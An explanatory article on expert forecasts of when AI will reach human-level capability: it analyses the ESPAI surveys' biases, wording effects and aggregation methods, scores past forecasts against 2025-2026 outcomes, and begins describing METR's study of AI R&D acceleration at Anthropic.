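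The deliberately vague invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people with strong feelings about human extinction would have no special reason to accept or refuse. This guards against self-selection well for the survey's findings about risk, but less well for the dates. A researcher who thinks predictions of human-level AI are a waste of time could guess from that phrase what the survey would ask. The invitation also linked to the earlier surveys, and the abstract of the 2016 paper is entirely about when AI will reach various milestones. So the people most likely to have given very late dates, or to have typed "never", could have recognized the subject and declined.

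AI Impacts also tried to estimate how large the bias could be. People who work on AI safety probably respond more often, and a few wrote in to make sure their colleagues had received invitations. But only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and AI safety researchers could hardly make up a larger share than that. If everyone in that group had given HLMI an 80% chance by 2047, the average among the remaining respondents would still be about 47%.

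Some people decline to take the surveys because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link for explaining why they declined. Only twelve of the tens of thousands who received it gave a reason, and two of them objected to what they thought such research leads to. An informal poll suggested that opinions might account for a tenth of all refusals. If that tenth would have given HLMI only a 10% chance by 2047, and all other nonrespondents had the same views as the respondents, including them would again lower the average from 50% to about 47%.

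AI Impacts could compare the people who answered with the people it invited for two groups. Women took part at about two thirds of the usual rate, but they were only about a tenth of those invited, so their low response rate can't have changed the average much. People with a first degree from Asia took part at 84% of the usual rate. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers who had studied there expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America. A sample with the right share of them would therefore have produced an earlier date, whereas critics suspect that a more representative sample would have produced a later one.

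AI Impacts' strongest check applies only to the risk estimates. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of a catastrophe, the same as the whole group, so enthusiasts and worriers can't have created that figure. The FAQ doesn't make this comparison for the HLMI dates, although the same answers would allow it.

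All the identified sources of bias are small, and they don't all shift the forecasts in the same direction. Only a large hidden difference between respondents and non-respondents would move the HLMI date by decades. AI Impacts mentions a direct way to look for such a difference: pay some respondents much more than $50 and estimate the effect. If most people offered a large payment responded, and their dates matched the usual ones, non-response bias would be a much weaker objection.

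### Are the questions slanted?

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, complained that many of the questions approach AI from the point of view of people who fear it will destroy humanity.

AI Impacts' reply is again mostly about the risk figures. Half of the respondents read about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. Three wordings of the main question about extinction produced medians of 5% or 10%. As for the dates, nothing in the definitions of HLMI and FAOL suggests danger, and it is hard to see why thinking about a catastrophe would make someone name 2047 instead of 2070.

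But one version of the complaint does apply to the dates. ESPAI asks when machines will be able to do everything but never directly whether they will, and people who are asked for a date tend to give one. AI Impacts says it words important questions in several ways to see whether the answers hold up. That is good practice, but it can't reveal a bias that all the versions share, and every version of the timing question takes for granted that a date is the thing to ask for.

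This is a reason not to treat the survey as a poll on whether HLMI will happen, and a weaker reason to distrust the dates given by researchers who expect it.

### Experts in AI, not in forecasting

Another objection is that the respondents are not experts in forecasting, and AI Impacts itself lists unreliable predictions among the survey's most serious limitations. Respondents disagree so widely that most of their predictions must be far from correct, whatever the right answer is.

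The average could still be good if individual errors are independent and cancel out, as they do when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox. But AI researchers go to the same conferences and use the same models, and in 2023 their forecasts moved together. If they all overlook the same obstacle or shortcut, averaging 2,778 answers won't remove the mistake. In Grace and colleagues' charts, the margin of error is narrower for the 2023 forecast than for the 2022 forecast because more people replied, not because they agreed more closely.

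AI Impacts gives two reasons why such guesses aren't worthless. First, the survey disproved the earlier claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about it. Second, governments can't avoid guessing. A decision to regulate AI now or leave it for a decade depends on some view of how fast it will develop, and the open guesses of many informed people are better than one official's unstated guess.

Both replies are sound, but they are better reasons to run the survey than to rely on a particular year. The answers do show that a near date is a respectable opinion in the field. The average forecast in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. In a group of this size, a few eccentrics can't account for that result, and a one-in-ten chance within four years deserves some government preparation, whatever the median is. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates that call for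 more careful analysis.

### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the survey for the fourth time in December 2024, and more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences answered. The median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd cites this forecast, which had already proved wrong when the results came out in September 2026.

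The 21-month delay matters more for this survey than for most. When critics asked why it first released the 2023 results without peer review, AI Impacts answered that journals are slow and that AI surveys are much more interesting sooner than later. The journal version appeared in October 2025, two years after the researchers filled in the survey. Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed the field of AGI forecasting in April 2026, still used 2047 as the survey's forecast for HLMI.

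The newest ESPAI answers are two years old. Respondents had not yet seen AI score above 90% on FrontierMath or complete three-hour software tasks fairly reliably. By the 2023 survey, the events of little more than a year had cut researchers' expected wait for HLMI by a third.

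## Why do the answers run from 20 years to 200?

People sometimes say that experts expect AI to surpass human intelligence in anything from 20 years to 200. The same two numbers appear in the 2023 answers to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), although the saying may have another origin. AI Impacts asked respondents for the number of years until full automation of labor (FAOL) would be 50% likely. In the unaveraged answers, which Adamczewski lists, the median was 70 years and the middle 70% ran from 20 to 200. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the median was 20 years and the middle 70% ran from 7 to 50.

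| Years until the event is | HLMI: median (middle 70%) | FAOL: median (middle 70%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% likely | 5 (2 to 20) | 40 (10 to 100) |
| 50% likely | 20 (7 to 50) | 70 (20 to 200) |
| 90% likely | 50 (15 to 100) | 100 (35 to 500) |

Ranges this wide could mean that researchers disagree about AI, or that their answers depend heavily on how they are asked. ESPAI helps separate these explanations because AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to different versions of a question. Large random groups hold nearly the same opinions on average, so if two groups give very different answers, the difference comes from the versions they were given.

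### Every task or every occupation

Asking about occupations instead of tasks has the largest effect. The average forecast put FAOL (occupations) 75 years after HLMI (tasks) in the 2016 survey, 104 years after in 2022 and 69 years after in 2023. The gap also appears in the raw answers, where the median probability given for the next 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

Together, the forecasts for tasks and jobs imply a period of about seven decades in which machines beat people at every task but still cannot do at least one job. Grace and colleagues find this surprising, since jobs consist largely of tasks. AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no single respondent predicted this gap.

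Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a later date, since companies take time to adopt new machines. But AI Impacts told both groups to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether it would be adopted. Some respondents may have forgotten this instruction, which is easier to do when the question is about jobs.

The order of the questions is a better explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. AI Impacts then asked them to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and to estimate when that would happen. Someone who has just given 150 years for the hardest job she can think of can't sensibly give 40 years for all jobs. The HLMI group wasn't asked these questions first and may have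 had ordinary tasks in mind. The hardest jobs that respondents named tended to be close to their own work, with computing and mathematics the most common category (91 answers), ahead of the sciences (77) and healthcare (56).

Some respondents may also take "task" to mean a short, self-contained piece of work. A manager has to notice what needs doing and take responsibility for the result, and these respondents might not count either as a task. For them, HLMI would be easier to achieve than FAOL, so their two dates wouldn't conflict.

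Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. A future survey could test the effect of question order by asking half of the HLMI group to name the hardest task they can think of before they give a date. If their dates were decades later than the other half's, most of the gap would come from what people had in mind when they answered.

The public mostly hears the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

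### Naming a year or naming a probability

The format of the question has a smaller effect. A 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away based on the answers of respondents who named years, and 34 years away based on the answers of those who named probabilities.

The same thing happened with a single, familiar job. AI Impacts asked one group how likely it was that machines could do the work of a retail salesperson by 2043, and the median answer was 50%. It asked the other group for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and about 85% of them named 2043 or earlier. If both groups had held the same beliefs, only about half of the second group should have named a year that early.

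*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the question format shifts the HLMI forecast by about 20 years in each survey. It concludes that AI researchers don't seem to be answering from a self-consistent model of the future. Each person saw only one format, so the evidence is about the group rather than any individual. But two random halves of the same profession gave waits that differ by a factor of two, so neither figure should be taken as what researchers "really" think. AI Impacts found this sensitivity in its early surveys and has kept every version of the questions since, so that readers can see how much the answers vary.

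### Same question, different answers

Neither effect can explain the range from 20 to 200 years, because everyone in that range answered the same question in the same format. Changing the wording moves the whole range to 7 to 50 years, but the top is still about seven times the bottom.

Differences in background explain little of this range. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, but Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of time in the field or number of citations.

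The sweeping definitions can't be the main cause either, since experts also disagree about whether AI will achieve narrowly defined things. In the group that gave probabilities for the retail job by 2043, the middle half of answers ran from 30% to 90%. Sarma and colleagues cite a similar split from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025. The most confident quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and the least confident quarter gave it 30% or less.

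Opinion about FAOL is polarised. Adamczewski drew a curve for each respondent and read off the probability of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100. For both years, the answers form two big clusters, one near zero and the other near 100%. The HLMI answers don't split like this at any date.

The raw answers suggest why. A researcher who gave all three median answers for FAOL would be 80% sure that it will take between 40 and 100 years. Yet about three in ten respondents gave a 50% date of 20 years or less, or of 200 years or more, far outside that range. For HLMI, the median answers amount to being 80% sure of 5 to 50 years, which covers most respondents' 50% dates. Given how much respondents disagreed, the typical one was much too sure about FAOL but about as unsure as warranted about HLMI. When confident people disagree, their probabilities that something will happen by a given year cluster near 0% and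 100%.

The question format probably adds to the split. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) within 50 years was 10%, and curves fitted to such answers stay low for a long time. More than half of the people who named years put the chance of FAOL by 2093 at 50% or higher.

Many researchers may not realise how divided they are. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and 44% said "not much", 46% said a moderate amount and only 10% said a lot.

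### How the answers become one forecast

AI Impacts has to fit a curve to each respondent's three points before it can combine the answers, because some respondents named years and others named probabilities. The probabilities also cover different periods in the two questions, with the longest being 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL. That difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and AI Impacts kept it so that the surveys would stay comparable.

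The type of curve has little effect on the combined forecast. Adamczewski informally estimates that AI Impacts' gamma curves fit more than 15% of the answers extremely badly, but curves that match every answer exactly give almost the same forecast.

The method of combining the curves matters much more. Suppose Mei and Lars each think FAOL's yearly chance of arriving stays constant, but Mei's median wait is 20 years and Lars's is 200. Averaging their medians gives 110 years. Averaging their probabilities instead gives a 50% chance after 52 years, when Mei's probability is 84% and Lars's is 16%.

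Averaging dates doesn't work for ESPAI because AI Impacts counted "never" as 100 million years. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years, and about three answers of 100 million years among the roughly 390 people who named years would be enough to produce that mean.

AI Impacts therefore averages the probabilities for each year. Adamczewski takes the median probability instead. To show the difference, we can add a third person to the example, Priya, whose median wait is 70 years. Her curve always lies between the other two, so it is the median curve.

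| Years until the combined chance is | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the three probabilities | 15 | 59 | 213 |
| Median of the three probabilities | 23 | 70 | 163 |

The average reaches 20% sooner than the median, mostly because of Mei's forecast, and Lars's forecast keeps it below 80% for more than two centuries. The median would be the same however extreme their forecasts were. Adamczewski found the same pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations in the survey, with the median forecast reaching low probabilities later than the average and high probabilities sooner.

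Medians have their own weakness when opinion is split. If 51 people give an event a 5% chance and 49 give it 95%, the median is 5%. If two of the 51 switch to 95%, the median jumps to 95%, while the average rises only from 49% to 51%. A median curve can therefore rise steeply and make a divided profession look confident.

Adamczewski also considers the geometric mean of odds, a method that gives more weight to extreme forecasts. The ordinary average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%. If the first forecast drops to 0.1%, the average barely changes, to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. However, a single forecast of 0% can make the whole result zero, and many ESPAI respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%. That leaves the average and the median, and Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is better.

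### 2047, 2073 or 2110

Adamczewski's preferred forecast uses medians and combines the answers about HLMI and FAOL. Here it is beside the two forecasts made with AI Impacts' method.

| Forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI, average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

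The FAOL figures are from Adamczewski's recalculation, which is why the middle one is 2110 and not the published 2116.

The year 2843 results from averaging the respondents' estimates. A large minority gave FAOL hardly any chance for centuries, and the average can't reach 80% until their estimates rise. The median reaches 80% as soon as half of the respondents' estimates do.

The move from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from including the FAOL answers, rather than from using medians. When Adamczewski keeps the two questions apart, the median method gives nearly the same 50% years as the published one. A LessWrong post that shared the reanalysis was titled *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told*. That is a fair complaint about articles that quote only the HLMI date, but the reanalysis did not find that researchers expect HLMI any later.

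Merging the two questions is debatable. Adamczewski argues that they ask about practically the same event, and that readers who get two dates will pick the one they like. AI Impacts already merges the two formats, whose answers also differ a lot, so objecting only to this merger would be odd. But if respondents did understand tasks and occupations differently, the merged date of 2073 is not a forecast for either event. The date also depends on how the answers are weighted. Adamczewski gave the two questions equal weight, although more than twice as many people answered about HLMI. Counting every person equally would have produced an earlier date.

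### How much of the range is disagreement about AI

By a rough calculation, about two thirds of the variance, a standard measure of spread, is between people who answered the same question in the same format. About a quarter comes from whether the question was about tasks or occupations, and less than a tenth comes from the format. The calculation measures waits in doublings, so the step from 20 years to 40 counts as much as the step from 100 to 200, and it assumes that equal numbers of people answer each version.

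The two thirds is an upper limit on how much researchers disagree about the world, because some of it must come from carelessness. AI Impacts threw out answers from about 200 people who had rated an event less likely by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible, but subtler mistakes will have remained. People also read the definitions in different ways.

The wording effects are a further reason for caution. If asking about occupations instead of tasks can move the median answer from 20 years to 70, many respondents can't have held a firm belief in either number. Adamczewski acknowledges in a footnote that purists might call expert opinion on the subject undefined or unstable instead of divided.

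Still, the disagreement is real and large. Researchers differ by a factor of seven even on the HLMI question, and they also disagree about shop work and mathematics problems, where the wording leaves less room for confusion. The wording does explain the figure of 200 years, since the same point in the ranking of answers to the HLMI question is 50 years.

A single median year leaves out nearly all of this. The forecast with a median of 2047 also gives HLMI a 20% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 20% chance of arriving after 2110, so an official who hears only "2047" may wrongly conclude that there are two decades to prepare. Adamczewski advises against quoting the median alone and suggests giving the 20% and 80% years instead. Even those years don't show how much respondents disagree. In the merged forecast, the median chance by 2048 is 20%, but a quarter of respondents were below 1% and another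 quarter were above 60%.

All these answers also date from October 2023, so "20 to 200 years" meant 2043 to 2223. The three years since then matter most for the shortest forecasts. The 15% of respondents who gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within seven years meant by 2030, which is now less than four years away.

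## How accurate have earlier forecasts been, and whose were best?

The founders of AI research were the first to forecast that machines would soon do everything people can do, and they were wrong by decades. Herbert Simon wrote the most quoted of these forecasts, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) gives the usual date for the sentence, 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who looked up the original sources of many old forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1985 or 1980, and machines were nowhere near meeting the forecast in either year.

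Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep doing some manual work, operating earth-moving equipment, and providing face-to-face services. Simon's reasoning was that even if machines can do every job, it makes economic sense to use them where their advantage over people is greatest and leave the rest to people. In context, the forecast is milder about employment, but Simon still wrongly predicted that machines would be able to do any job.

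Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in about 1978. By 1970, his guess for a machine that far surpasses any person was 1994, give or take ten years, so his date had slipped 16 years in eight. At least one famous failed forecast may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the same article got Alan Turing's first name wrong.

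Computer scientists as a group were less optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 of them, which Muehlhauser also describes, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. No computer had reached that level by 2022, so only the last group was right.

### Always twenty years away?

In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the skeptics' claim that forecasters always put human-level AI twenty years away. They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI at roughly human level. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range and the year given a 50% chance when someone named one. A few people had predicted only AI somewhat below or far above human level, and he kept their dates unchanged.

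Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 (34%) said human-level AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and the times they gave until AI's arrival were distributed much like those in the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts predicted no better than anyone else, and that newer predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones. They had expected experts to do badly, because people get good at a kind of judgment when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody who predicts human-level AI gets that feedback. They found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

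Both of Armstrong and Sotala's main conclusions are now in doubt. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces their comparison between experts and non-experts to a misread spreadsheet. The column they took as a list of experts recorded how each prediction was made, and their 62 "experts" were the entries that relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appear in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made a mistake.

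AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a different flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. For example, a 1990 prediction of AI within 15 years had failed by 2012, but a 1990 prediction of AI within 40 years couldn't fail until 2030. Failed predictions are therefore mostly short-range ones, so comparing them with the whole set can't show whether newer predictions are any good.

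The twenty-year pattern still appears, but it is weaker. Armstrong counted the predictions again, this time by the predictor's background. A wait of 10 to 25 years appeared in 54% of the predictions from people working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 47% of those from futurists, 27% of those from other AI researchers and 13% of the rest. So the pattern is found mainly among enthusiasts. Muehlhauser notes that about 70% of the individual predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people whom one writer interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A search among other groups might have found a different pattern.

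Repeatedly predicting that AI is twenty years away isn't necessarily a mistake either. Someone who thinks AI has the same chance of arriving every year should keep giving that answer until it arrives.

Most forecasts of human-level AI can't be scored yet. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, found that those made since 2000 had a median date of 2042. To judge whose forecasts are good, we have to look at smaller milestones with nearer dates.

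### Forecasts for 2025

In 2023 Asterisk compared AI researchers' forecasts for the 32 specific milestones in the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) with what AI had done since, and at first look judged the forecasts "just right".

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, provides a more precise test. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. AI Digest recruited them mostly through its newsletter and its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030. If enthusiasts overrate AI, their forecasts for the end of 2025 should have been much too high.

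| Benchmark | What the AI has to do | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real problems in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
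| OSWorld | Simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two median forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. That is a good record for a year in which scores rose so much, but the FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median answer given before the announcement was around 30% too low and the median given after it was around 10% too high, so the two errors nearly cancelled out.

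The respondents were less accurate about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, while many had assumed it would double or triple. They overestimated public concern, however. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

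More than a third of those who answered each question also gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the result. The result fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, but only 58% of those for revenue. People may be less careful when forecasting further ahead. *Forecasting AI 2025 Update* (Carlini, 2025) asked people for ranges they were 90% sure of on questions about 2027, including how AI would rank in a programming contest. The ranges for that question were so narrow and scattered that no result could fall within more than half of them.

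### Too slow in 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in August 2025 and forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but AI passed it a year early. Seven months before Todd, and with less information, the AI Digest respondents had made a better forecast of 40% for the end of 2025. Todd also forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard problems from programming contests. That was well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI reached 53% by the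 end of 2025.

The table below gives the groups' own figures on other questions. METR's time horizon, in the second row, is the length of the software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time.

| Question | Forecasts | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When will AI win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students? (asked in 2022) | Experts 2030, superforecasters 2035 | July 2025 |
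| METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 (asked in April and May 2026) | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | Just over 3 hours before the survey closed |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The Olympiad forecasts in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* fit Todd's ranking. Experts expected the milestone to take eight years and superforecasters thirteen, but it took about three. By spring 2026, however, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so superforecasters can no longer be assumed to expect slow progress.

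Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the speed of AI progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts were halfway between the faster trend and the slower one, and the faster trend continued. Todd also misread low scores. Going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so AI may be closer to doing well on a test than its low score suggests. If other forecasters made the same two mistakes, their errors on mathematics, programming and revenue partly share the same causes and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

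*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, was more accurate than most forecasts. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. It forecast annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, but Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $65 billion a year. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had forecast for five months later.

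### The largest miss

AI researchers' forecasts were most wrong about mathematics. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would solve long-standing open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems. The combined forecast was 27 years, ten years longer than the forecast for installing the electrical wiring in a new house. In the December 2024 survey, the median forecast was about 2054, 30 years away.

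Less than two years later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the Millennium problems. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The communities behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

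The researchers predicted a wait about fifteen times longer than the actual one. The error was larger under the survey's definition, by which a task is feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year. A proof in November 2026 therefore suggests that the task was feasible by about November 2025.

Other groups also expected a longer wait, but they were less far off. In 2025 the LEAP experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2027 and, as Murphy and colleagues report, 60% by 2040. Their question was easier because substantial help from AI was enough. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, had a median of December 2035 from only 17 forecasters. The question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so the Riemann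 proof does not settle it. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to expect such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

One surprise doesn't prove that a forecast was unreasonable, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Someone who gives an event the same chance every year, with a median wait of 30 years, gives it about a 4.5% chance of happening in the first two years. But Todd notes that AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026, so the Riemann proof was not isolated luck, and researchers had misjudged how hard mathematics is for AI.

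In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something whose timing nobody can predict. They argued that people are fairly good at estimating how long a known kind of hard work will take, but not at predicting when someone will have a new idea. They added that predictions of human-level AI which assume only hard work, such as steady growth in computing power, have to show that no new ideas are needed. The mathematics forecast shows that people can also make the opposite error, expecting an obstacle to last decades when it is overcome in two years.

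### What company leaders predicted

The heads of AI companies tended to make the opposite mistake. These are some of their forecasts that named a date. They come from Gizmodo and from *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades prominent predictions.

| Who | Forecast | In December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code in 2025 | Missed |
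| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than all humans combined by 2030 | Open |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AGI "probably" before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 | Open |

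Amodei's forecast of "2026 or 2027" is hard to score because "almost all things" is vague. AI is already better than almost everyone at mathematics. But AI companies still depend on human researchers with less than a month of 2026 left, so 2026 looks too early, at least if "almost all things" includes AI research.

By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had judged five predictions and found that only one, an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, had come true. Three of the four misses are in the table, and the fourth is computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. This record seems to contradict Todd's view that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

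The two results differ mainly because AI Forecast Ledger counts a prediction as missed if it comes true after its deadline, while Todd considers how late it was. Amodei's forecast about code is an example. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. If the forecast was about Anthropic, it was about nine months late, which is within Todd's range. If it was about all the world's code, it was later than that, and Anthropic's figure is a poor guide because few companies use AI so heavily.

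Leaders who have been slightly early about near events could still be several years early about AGI, because an error that is small over six months can be large over several years. Todd's rule amounts to multiplying the time they predict by a number between one and three. Amodei made the "2026 or 2027" forecast in January 2025, when the end of 2027 was three years away. Tripling that gives nine years, or the end of 2033. Todd proposes the rule only for short forecasts, and it may not hold for longer ones.

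The same measure allows a rough comparison between groups. Company leaders predicted waits up to three times too short. The experts' predicted wait for Olympiad gold was nearly three times too long, the superforecasters' more than four times, and ESPAI respondents' predicted wait for a famous open problem about fifteen times. So Todd is right about the direction of each group's errors, and the leaders clearly did better on mathematics than the researchers surveyed. But the experts' Olympiad forecast was no worse than a leader's forecast at the late end of Todd's range.

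Counting only the leaders who predicted fast progress, in a period when progress was fast, also makes leaders as a group look better informed than they were. That count would leave out Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce and compared the excitement about AGI to "hypnosis".

### Which forecasts get scored

Todd chose which forecasts to compare after seeing the results, at the end of an unusually fast 18 months of AI progress. Asterisk's check in 2023 had found researchers about right. However, the forecasters had given their answers in advance, and Todd includes several embarrassing forecasts of his own, so he probably didn't just pick the misses that suited his argument. AI Forecast Ledger is biased in the other direction, because it collects the predictions that attracted the most attention, and those are rarely cautious.

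A more serious problem is that people can only score questions with clear answers and near dates. Most of these are about mathematics, programming and other work on a computer, where AI has improved fastest. AI Digest chose about half of its questions to track the automation of AI research, and companies train their models to do well on some of the same benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that the tasks in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real AI research, which can involve millions of lines of code. None of the benchmarks above tests physical work, which HLMI also requires. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect by now on GDP or employment, the broadest measures of its effects.

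The record is therefore a good reason to expect AI to reach the next milestones in mathematics and software sooner than most experts say. It is a weaker reason to change one's estimate of when HLMI will arrive, and it has little bearing on whether HLMI ever will.

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast benchmark results slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Epoch AI uses Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, to explain how two people can agree on benchmarks but disagree about HLMI. Lifland had a median date for AGI of around 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think can be inferred from a high benchmark score about the rest of human work.

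## What dates do forecasters give at the end of 2026?

The earliest prominent forecasts put a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, while the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming that AGI arrives this century. As recently as August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected SAR sooner than anyone else at the AI Futures Project, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, announced that they all now thought SAR was likely to arrive in 2027, mainly because of a study of a single company.

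### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic improves its models than it used to. The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but it used Anthropic's AI for free in the analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR saw the scores of unreleased models but neither asked for nor got a chance to try them.

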